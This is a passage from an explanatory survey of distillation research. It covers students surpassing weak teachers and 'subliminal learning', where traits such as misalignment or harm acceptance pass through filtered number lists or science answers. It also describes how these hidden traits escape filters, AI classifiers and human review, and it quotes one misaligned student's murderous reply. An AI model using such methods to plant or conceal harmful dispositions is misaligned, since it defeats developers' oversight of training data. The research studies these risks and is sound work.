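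*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in networks that learn their own features. The artificial images contained easy clues, hard clues or both, and the teacher could use only the easy ones. It therefore labelled images with both kinds of clue correctly but could only guess on images with hard clues alone. With plenty of data, the student learned the hard clues too and reached almost zero error while disagreeing with many of the teacher's wrong labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose almost to the teacher's level.

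### Teachers with systematic errors

A systematic error limits how far a student can get ahead. Yao and colleagues proved this for a simple nonlinear model. On average, training on the teacher's labels moves a well-pretrained student towards the truth as long as its distance from the truth is greater than

φ / μ

where φ is a bound on the teacher's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student in. Random errors average out over many examples, so φ doesn't include them. Once the student is closer than this, the theorem no longer guarantees progress, and its accuracy levels off.

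Spurious correlations are a common source of systematic error. Most photographs of cows show them in pastures and most photographs of camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to go by the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed how this affects a student. In their regression model, a minority group, such as cows in deserts, makes up a fraction η_ℓ of the teacher's labelled data and a fraction η_u of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

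If the two fractions are equal, the student always beats its teacher given enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. For example, suppose images such as cows in deserts make up 5 percent of the teacher's data. Raising their share of the student's data from 10 to 50 percent makes the squared difference 81 times as large. Balancing the student's data, a natural remedy for a spurious correlation, may therefore remove the student's advantage, presumably because the teacher then labels many more images of a kind it rarely saw.

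Experiments on real classification tasks supported the theory. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues proposed training the student on the weak labels and then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs when the two fractions were far apart, and it didn't require identifying the minority group. All of these results concern whether a student surpasses its teacher, and a student that does may still rely somewhat on the background.

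### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Most of this work measures only accuracy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether four other properties pass from a weak teacher to a stronger student. The teacher was a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and the student one with 410 million, both very small by current standards. The researchers measured:

- fairness, as the difference between the shares of men and women that the model predicted to have a high income;
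- robustness to unfamiliar style, as accuracy on reviews rewritten in, for example, Shakespearean English;
- adversarial robustness, as accuracy on text altered to mislead a model;
- privacy, as how much of the emails in its training data an attacker could extract from the model.

For each property, they first trained neither model for it, then only the teacher, and then both. They trained for a property by changing the loss or the training method. The table shows whether the student did better than its teacher on the property.

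| Trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Adversarial text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A student with a "no" in the table may still have inherited the property from its teacher. Students of fairness-trained teachers were fairer than students of the control teacher, which had no special training, but they were not fairer than their own teachers. Adversarial training raised the teacher's accuracy on altered text from 71 to 78 percent. That teacher's student was more robust than the control's student but less robust than the teacher itself.

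Privacy hardly passed from teacher to student. After the teacher had privacy training, an attacker could extract 14 percent of the email text from it, down from 18 percent, but could still extract 44 percent from the student, down from 45. Privacy training limits what a model memorizes from its own data. The student trained on different emails, and the teacher's outputs didn't teach it not to memorize them. When the student also had privacy training, its share fell to 26 percent. Fairness, unlike privacy, shows up in the labels, so the student can learn it by imitation.

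### Averaging over many teachers

Random errors also cancel when a student learns from many teachers. Suppose each teacher's error has a part b that all of them share and an independent random part with variance σ². If the student learns the average of k teachers, its expected squared error is

b² + σ² / k

With b = 1 and σ² = 9, a single teacher has an error of 10, while a student of ten teachers has an error of 1.9. The student is much better than any of its teachers, but it inherits all of their shared error, which makes up a tenth of each teacher's total error and over half of the student's.

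In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that chess models can surpass their human teachers in this way. They trained 50-million-parameter language models on text transcripts of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating and was not given the players' ratings. They then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish at several levels.

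| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

The low temperature is essential. In the theory, a model that imitates its data perfectly plays each move as often as the players do on average. Its expected result is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the model plays the most common move more often, as if the players had voted on it.

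Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. The model learns probabilities of 0.4 for the best move and 0.2 for each blunder. At T = 1 it is no better than the players, but at T = 0.1 it plays the best move 99.7 percent of the time. If all three players make the same blunder instead, the model learns 0.4 for the best move and 0.6 for the blunder. At T = 0.1 it then blunders 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for each of its teachers.

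Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can surpass a single teacher whose mistakes are completely random. A student can also surpass several teachers if each is good in different positions and plays at random in the rest. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. The models that did surpass their players gained most of their advantage by playing much better in a small share of positions.

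The study measured only playing strength, but we can extend the voting argument to quirks. At a low temperature, the student should show an odd habit almost every time if most teachers respond to the situation that way, and almost never if only a few do. The rare habit would return at a higher temperature, because changing the temperature affects how we sample from the model but not its weights.

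### Selecting the correct answers

A student can also surpass its teacher if someone removes the teacher's worse outputs before training, as the Qwen team did with wrong solutions. That normally requires knowing the right answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead used a dataset with known answers to train a small network that predicts, from the teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then used this network to choose the teacher's most trustworthy answers on other datasets of the same type.

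In some experiments, a model was its own teacher and improved by training on its own answers. The table gives percentage scores on general-knowledge questions and competition mathematics. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Teacher | Student | Task | Before training | Unselected answers | Selected answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
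| Qwen3-0.6B | Same model | Knowledge | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | Same model | Knowledge | 43.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same model | Mathematics | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

Selected answers were nearly as useful as true ones. Selection didn't have to be very accurate, since only 69 percent of the answers kept from the Qwen3-1.7B teacher were correct. In the first row, the student was already far better than its teacher before training, so finishing ahead is weak evidence of surpassing it. The rows where a model taught itself are better evidence, because the trained model beat the one that wrote its training answers.

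But selection explains only a small part of those gains. Qwen3-0.6B gained 9.0 points when trained on its own selected answers and 6.6 when trained on its own answers chosen at random. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 8.5 and 7.9. Random answers may have helped because these were pretrained models that still had to learn the format of the task. Training a model on its own answers could also make it give its most common answer more often, much as lowering the temperature would.

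Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured correctness and not other traits. But we can calculate what selection does to the share of training examples that show some trait:

share after selection = share before × (accuracy of examples with the trait / accuracy of all examples)

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems, of which 600 are correct and 200 contain a remark doubting today's date. If the remark is unrelated to whether the solution is correct, 120 of the correct solutions contain it. Keeping only the correct solutions raises the accuracy of the training data from 60 to 100 percent, but the share containing the remark stays at 20 percent. A student trained on them could become much better at mathematics than its teacher and still doubt the date just as often.

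Selection changes how common such a trait is only if the trait correlates with right or wrong answers. If the remark led the teacher into errors, so that only half of the solutions containing it were correct, its share would fall to about 17 percent. If instead 70 percent of them were correct, perhaps because the teacher makes the remark in its more careful solutions, its share would rise to about 23 percent. Developers who keep the highest-scoring outputs instead of the correct ones also select for whatever traits the scorer rewards. If the scorer favors long answers, they will select for length even when it adds nothing.

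The calculation assumes that the trait is visible in some of the examples. A disposition such as avoiding harm may not appear in any solution to a math problem, so filtering for correct answers may not remove it. In one later experiment, a disposition did survive this kind of filtering.

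## Hidden traits passed between models with the same starting weights

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those lists, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. The paper called this effect subliminal learning. It also showed that harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way, and that the transfer usually failed when the two models had different starting weights. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nobody selected the students for being better than their teachers, so this work concerns only inheritance.

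### Numbers, code and reasoning

Each experiment started from a single model and had four steps:

1. The researchers made a teacher by giving the model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.
2. The teacher wrote number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems.
3. A filter removed any explicit reference to the trait.
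4. The original model, without the trait, trained on what was left. The researchers then tested this student for the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the number version. The system prompt tells the teacher that it loves, for example, cats and thinks about them all the time. Each request gives a few three-digit numbers and asks for more, and the filter rejects any answer containing anything but numbers and separators.

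Cloud and colleagues compared their students with the original model and with a student of a control teacher, which wrote numbers without the system prompt. The students acquired their teachers' preferences for several animals and trees. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 percent of answers, the control teacher's student in 2.9 percent, and the cat-loving teacher's student in 91.1 percent, about as often as its teacher.

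Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful or antisocial answers. They had fine-tuned it on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. The teacher wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the correct answer. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Hughes (2026) took the headline of a news report, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, from one student's reply. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

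Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured trait transfer from a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. A student trained on 40,000 of the teacher's number lists gave unsafe answers to 33.7 percent of 300 test questions according to AI judges, and 38.0 percent according to human judges. The control teacher's student gave unsafe answers to 2.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

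To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, showed them labelled examples first, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The strongest evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning is that students based on a different model mostly don't pick up the teacher's traits from them. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different OpenAI models. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably began from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The *Nature* version slightly loosens the requirement to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

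### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and suppose the teacher has changed them by a small step Δ_T. For some input, let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by approximately

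J Δ_T

The student starts from θ₀ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate of η, which sets the size of the step, the student's weights change by

Δ_S = η · JᵀJ · Δ_T

The student's step is therefore the teacher's step multiplied by the matrix JᵀJ. This matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that it can't turn a vector by more than 90 degrees. We can check this by multiplying the two steps together:

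Δ_T · Δ_S = η · |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. If it is zero, JΔ_T is zero and the student doesn't move. Otherwise, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. This holds for every input, so it also holds for any mixture of inputs, even if they are unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the teacher's step reduced some loss by gradient descent, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

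As an example, take a model with two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Suppose that its preference for owls is a and its output on number prompts is a + 2b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. For the number prompts, J is (1, 2), so

JᵀJ = [1 2; 2 4]

With η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.01, 0.02). This raises its preference for owls to 0.01, even though it wasn't trained on owls. If it trains until its number output matches the teacher's, it ends with a = 0.02 and b = 0.04, which gives it a fifth of the teacher's preference. If we added a second kind of prompt, for which the output is a − b, the student could match both outputs only with a = 0.1 and b = 0, so it would inherit the whole preference.

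In a real network, J depends on the weights, so a student that starts from different weights has a different J. Suppose its number output is −a + 2b. To raise this output towards 0.1, the student takes the step (−0.01, 0.02), which lowers its preference for owls. The matrix that links the two steps combines two different sets of derivatives, so it need not be positive semidefinite.

The theorem assumes that both steps are small and that the student learns from the teacher's actual outputs. With sampled text, the result holds only on average. The theorem also guarantees the direction of the inherited change but not its size, so the change may be too small to notice. A teacher made with a system prompt has the same weights as the original model, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment.

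The small-step assumption matters in practice. Stanton and colleagues found that starting image classifiers from their teachers' initial weights did not make them agree with the teachers more often. Those weights were random, and training changed them a great deal. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model much less, so the theorem should be more reliable there.

### Learning digits from noise

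Cloud and colleagues tested the theorem on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs, but its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same earlier layers. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes able to classify digits. In the earlier experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student that had never seen a 3 learned to recognise 3s, but it could learn from the teacher's probabilities for that digit. The student in this experiment had neither images of digits nor the teacher's digit outputs.

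Li and colleagues ran a version that shows which conditions are necessary. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 percent.

| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only the extra outputs' own layer trains | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, only the earlier layers train | 73.1% |

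The skill passed through the layers that both kinds of output share. Adding more extra outputs helped, up to about ten, but the best student reached only about 83 percent, below its teacher. Noise worked better than real images of digits, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating a wider range of the network's features.

The theorem covers only one training step, but these networks take many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore tracked the student's updates through training in 100 runs with different random seeds. With three extra outputs, accuracy averaged 55 percent and ranged from 26 to 76. About 78 percent of the updates pointed slightly in a direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine between the updates and that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction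 and 0 means a right angle.

When Kitkana and Arora removed only that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still learned its assigned task of matching the extra outputs as well as before. So in this network, the weak but persistent alignment causes the transfer.

### Divergence tokens

For language models, researchers first looked for the part of the numbers that carries the signal. One early proposal was token entanglement. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number such as 087, and vice versa.

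*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this idea and found that the trait still passed to the student when training excluded the entangled tokens. Schrodi's team instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same digits for most of a number list, but at a few positions one would write a 4 and the other a 7.

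*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on only these positions preserved the transfer, while leaving them out of the loss weakened it. The paper also measured how much a trait prompt changed the probability of each token in a sequence. On average, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67 percent of the total change when the trait was a preference for owls and 71 percent when it was malicious responses.

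*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared several ways of finding the tokens that pass on a trait, and divergence tokens worked best for most animals and models. But identifying divergence tokens requires comparing the teacher with other teachers that have different traits, and someone who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have those other teachers. The next section describes what happened when researchers masked divergence tokens in ordinary task data.

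Divergence tokens show where the teacher's trait affects the text, but they don't explain why learning to write 4 instead of 7 would give a student a preference for cats.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that students pick up hidden traits through what they call steering-vector distillation. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which each layer passes to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

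This also helps with applying the theorem to prompted teachers. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing the constants that the layer adds, which are part of the model's weights. A prompted teacher therefore behaves approximately like a copy of the student with slightly different weights, and the derivation above applies to that difference.

To measure the teacher's vector, the researchers averaged the difference that the trait prompt made to its activations. The student's vector was the average change produced by fine-tuning. The two became more alike as training went on, while a student of neutral numbers showed a similarity of only about 0.1. Four interventions tested whether the vectors caused the transfer:

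- Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, with the trait prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer.
- Adding the vector to a model with no trait prompt produced numbers that did pass on the trait.
- Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.
- Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait without any fine-tuning.

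The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals, and students generally inherited preferences for those that steering could easily make the model prefer. In Qwen, steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't inherit those preferences. Random vectors, which have no meaning, also passed from teacher to student but produced no recognisable trait. So a student may inherit an internal change that tests of its behaviour don't reveal.

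The vectors don't explain everything, since undoing the student's vector left some of the preference for cats in place. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also found that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. This is hard to reconcile with the vector explanation, because Blank and colleagues mainly studied prompted teachers, and in their experiments the student's activations did move towards the teacher's vector. The two studies may measure imitation differently.

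Both agree that the signal is not in the meaning of the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* added random noise to the weights of teachers and students, which made the transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama. Noise adds no information about animals, so the stronger transfer suggests that the effect depends on arbitrary details of the weights.

### Log-linearity

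Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general mechanism that needs no teacher-written data. It starts from an approximate regularity in language models called log-linearity. Let s be a system prompt, p a request and r a response. Then

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector that represents the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is one that represents the request and response together. Each has around 10,000 entries, which is very few compared with the number of possible texts. If we subtract the same expression with an empty system prompt, written ∅, we get

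log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

The left side measures how much more likely the system prompt makes the response. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, apply this to the owl experiment. The teacher wrote its numbers under the owl prompt, so the left side is positive on average, and each list correlates slightly with the owl direction φ(s) − φ(∅). Fine-tuning on thousands of lists adds up these correlations, so the student ends up behaving as if it had the owl prompt.

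Suppose each list pushes the student 0.05 units in the owl direction and also adds a random push of typical size 1. After 100 lists, the consistent part adds up to 5 and the random part is typically about 10, so the random part hides the preference. After 10,000 lists, the consistent part is 500 and the random part is typically about 100, so the preference is detectable.

If small correlations are enough to pass on a trait, they should also be found in data that no teacher with the trait wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues took ordinary preference data, which pairs a better and a worse response to each request, and kept the examples where a chosen system prompt most increased the model's preference for the better response. When the prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, a student trained on the selected examples answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Training on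 examples selected with other prompts gave a student a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

These effects also appeared in students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed this for misalignment and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. In every student model tested, the selected data increased the trait more than a random sample from the same dataset did.

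### Why different base models usually block the transfer

Log-linearity therefore doesn't explain why number lists fail to pass traits between different base models. Syla and Li assume that the vectors ψ(p, r) are roughly the same in all models, which implies that traits should pass between them. Divergence tokens don't explain the failure either, because a student with different weights can learn to predict the same tokens.

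The theorem gives the basic reason. Its guarantee that the student's step won't oppose the teacher's requires the two models to share starting weights. Blank and colleagues offer an account of how this works in a language model. Adding a cat vector has effects that depend on meaning, such as more talk of cats, and effects peculiar to the model, such as slightly different choices of digits. Filtering removes the first kind and leaves the second. Another model represents concepts differently, so we have no reason to expect it to link those digits with cats.

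Blank and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model's own steering vector helped it predict trait-influenced text. The vectors usually helped with text by the same model, but steering OLMo with its own vectors made its predictions of Qwen's number lists worse.

Hidden traits can also pass between model families. Dong and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a Qwen teacher that it was Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Claude or GPT, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a Gemma student on the lists for each identity. They removed all model names from the data and compared each student with one trained on numbers from an ordinary Qwen teacher. With enough data, the assigned identity ranked first in all five cases. This took 20,000 lists for Qwen (the teacher's real identity), 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT. Animal and plant preferences also passed between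 families, though more weakly and less reliably. Log-linearity might explain this transfer between families if models share some of the links between numbers and traits.

### How fragile the effect is

In open language models, subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small added matrices. The rank of these matrices determines how much they can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The best rank was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights instead. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

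The system prompt also affects how often an inherited trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's default prompt, which names the model. The student's answers mentioned wolves up to 50 percent of the time under that prompt, but no more than 20 percent under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Switching off the LoRA matrices at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

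Blank and colleagues found that whether the trait passes also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The trait passed with Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent. This is surprising because the theorem is about plain gradient descent. Their explanation is that a few very large gradients swamp the weak signal from the trait, and that Adam shrinks these large gradients. The theorem still holds for plain gradient descent, but the movement it guarantees is too small to pass on the trait.

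Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Their conclusion fits the evidence from open language models but not from digit classifiers, where the effect appears without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

### Amount of data, competing traits and trait strength

Dong and colleagues found that more data made the inherited trait stronger and more specific. With few examples, a student whose teacher preferred tigers might prefer lions, and several plant preferences turned into a preference for ferns or roses. The intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 number lists, but for 14 with 40,000. For plants, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 lists to 11 with 100,000. Unsafe answers also became more common with more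 data. AI judges rated 10.7 percent of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 lists from the evil teacher, 23.0 percent after 20,000, and 33.7 percent after 40,000.

Dong and colleagues kept the total amount of training at 60,000 lists and varied how many were different rather than repeated. The trait became stronger as the number of different lists rose. A test on a small sample may therefore miss a trait that appears when the developer trains on the full dataset.

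Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and let the student learn only a vector of the same kind, so they could measure how closely the two matched. The student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token. When it learned only from the tokens the teacher had sampled, its vector was still far from matching after tens of thousands of lists.

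The reason resembles the linear models described earlier. After k steps of training on full probabilities, the student has recovered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of the teacher's vector along a direction with eigenvalue λ, which here measures how strongly that direction affects the predicted numbers. As in those models, strong directions come first. In an experiment with only 500 lists, the student had recovered 99 percent along the strongest group of directions after 10,000 steps and 77 percent along the weakest. Sampled tokens add random noise, and by the time the student has learned the weak directions, it has amplified the noise there too. More passes through the same lists can't average this noise out, but fresh samples can, even for the same prompts.

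Logit distillation, which Google uses for Gemma, gives a student far more information per token than sampled text does. It may therefore pass on hidden traits with much less data than the number experiments suggest, although Chen's student had an easier task than a real student has, since it had to learn only a single vector. On-policy distillation may pass on less, for the reason given earlier, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also predicts that it will favour behaviours the student already shows.

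The order of traits in the teacher's prompt can also affect which one the student inherits. When Dong and colleagues gave a teacher both a favourite animal and a favourite plant, the student more readily inherited whichever came first. The other appeared as the amount of data increased. Mixing lists written under both orders made the student inherit the two more equally. A test with a small sample could therefore detect only the dominant trait.

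In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues instead varied the strength of the trait by steering teachers to different degrees. They trained students on harmless data from these teachers, then tested both on 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Their transfer ratios compare the student's change with the teacher's. In Llama-2, transfer appeared abruptly once steering passed a certain strength, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32. In Qwen2.5, transfer rose continuously, with ratios up to 0.61. In both cases the student's trait was much weaker than its teacher's, unlike the preference for cats in Li's experiment.

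### A preference without a teacher

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) showed that a student can acquire a preference from numbers that no model wrote. Long and Paulo trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to predict lists of numbers from 0 to 999 produced by a computer's random number generator. Training on all the numbers left the model's favourite animal roughly unchanged.

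They then estimated, for each number in each list, whether training on it would push the model towards or away from naming a particular animal. Finally, they trained the original model again on the same lists but masked the numbers that pushed it away from that animal. When they masked 27 percent of the numbers, the share of answers naming each animal changed as follows:

| Animal | Before training | After masking |
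|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |

Masking a selected half of the numbers raised the elephant's share to 92 percent, while masking numbers at random did almost nothing. Masking the numbers that favoured elephants reduced the elephant's share to about zero. Some animals the model rarely chose, such as snakes and dragons, gained only a few percentage points.

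This supports the central idea of log-linearity, that many small effects add up. The signal was also less concentrated than the work on divergence tokens suggests. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated effect and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1 percent to 50 percent across the ten groups, a pattern that a few special numbers could not produce.

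The model must already have arbitrary links between numbers and animals. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed or the order of the data. In the owl experiment, the teacher writes lists with more numbers that push the model towards owls than away from them. Long and Paulo produced the same kind of bias, towards elephants, by choosing which numbers to leave out, so the information about elephants came from their selection.

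### When the student improves

The mechanism doesn't depend on whether the student is better or worse than its teacher, because the formula for the student's step includes the teacher's change and the shared weights but not which answers are correct. Useful skills can therefore pass the same way quirks do. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on school mathematics problems and had it write only numbers. Students trained on those numbers became better at mathematics, while control students trained on shuffled lists improved much less. This shows that the students inherited some skill, but not that they surpassed their teacher.

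Suppose the two-weight model above has a third weight, c, which determines only how well it does mathematics. A student that learns from the teacher's numbers and from correct mathematics answers will raise c above the teacher's value and still end up with a = 0.02. It surpasses its teacher at mathematics and has a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls. In a real language model, the same weights affect many behaviours, so mathematics training might weaken or strengthen an unrelated preference.

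The reasoning experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closest to a case of a student surpassing its teacher. The student was trained on the teacher's correct solutions, which were better than the teacher's average output, and it still inherited the teacher's misalignment. But the researchers didn't test whether the student became better at mathematics than its teacher.

Developers often meet the theorem's main condition when they distil their own models. For example, they may train several specialists from one base model and merge them into a student that starts from the same weights. Shared starting weights make hidden transfer possible, but they don't show that a particular trait was passed on that way. Evidence from Google's Gemini models, discussed later, counts against this explanation for some of their traits.

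## Dispositions passed between model families through ordinary task data

A developer who distils another company's model usually trains a student with a different base model, so the theorem about shared starting weights gives no reason to expect hidden traits to pass. Lists of numbers mostly don't carry these traits between different base models, but worked solutions to science questions sometimes do. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) changed how willing a teacher was to accept harm to people, then had it answer science questions. Students with other base models shifted in the same direction when trained on the answers, an effect they called imprinting. They also measured ability and disposition in the same students, so we can compare each student with its teacher on both.

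### Teachers that differ in one disposition

Tang and Yen made a harm-avoiding teacher and a harm-accepting teacher by training copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 one-sentence scenarios. When a change carried a two percent chance of injury, the harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold it until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat the risk as low enough to proceed. During training, Tang and Yen pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer so that it had to learn the assigned one firmly. They also trained a control teacher on 22 sentences in the same format about neutral matters, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet.

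A pilot showed why the control was needed. Teachers in the pilot learned to agree or disagree with statements, and a control trained on unrelated statements reproduced 68 percent of the shift in harm acceptance when models answered directly. Most of that shift therefore came from the agree-or-disagree format. In the new format, the control teacher did not differ significantly from the original model.

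The main test was ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model avoids the harmful option. In other scenarios only property is at risk, and the test measures how often the model accepts the loss and pursues its goal. This second measure, which we call pragmatism, shows whether a model has become cautious about everything.

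The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6 percent of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 percent and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9 percent. The training moved the model much further towards accepting harm than towards avoiding it. It barely affected ability, as all the teachers scored between 74.0 and 74.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The teachers then answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that the original model and its three altered versions had each answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took one correct answer from the original model, one from the harm-accepting teacher and one from the harm-avoiding teacher. This gave them three training sets with the same questions and no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's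 Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Alibaba also developed the teachers' original model, but Qwen2.5-7B is older and smaller and has different weights.

### Ability and harm avoidance in the same students

The table gives percentages for each student before training and after training on each teacher's answers. Student accuracy is on 1,131 MMLU-Pro science questions that the students had not trained on. The last two rows give the teachers' scores, with accuracy on all of MMLU-Pro.

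| Model | Measure | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | 36.5 | 54.8 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| | Harm avoidance | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Accuracy | 38.6 | 46.9 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| | Harm avoidance | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Accuracy | 60.2 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| | Harm avoidance | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |
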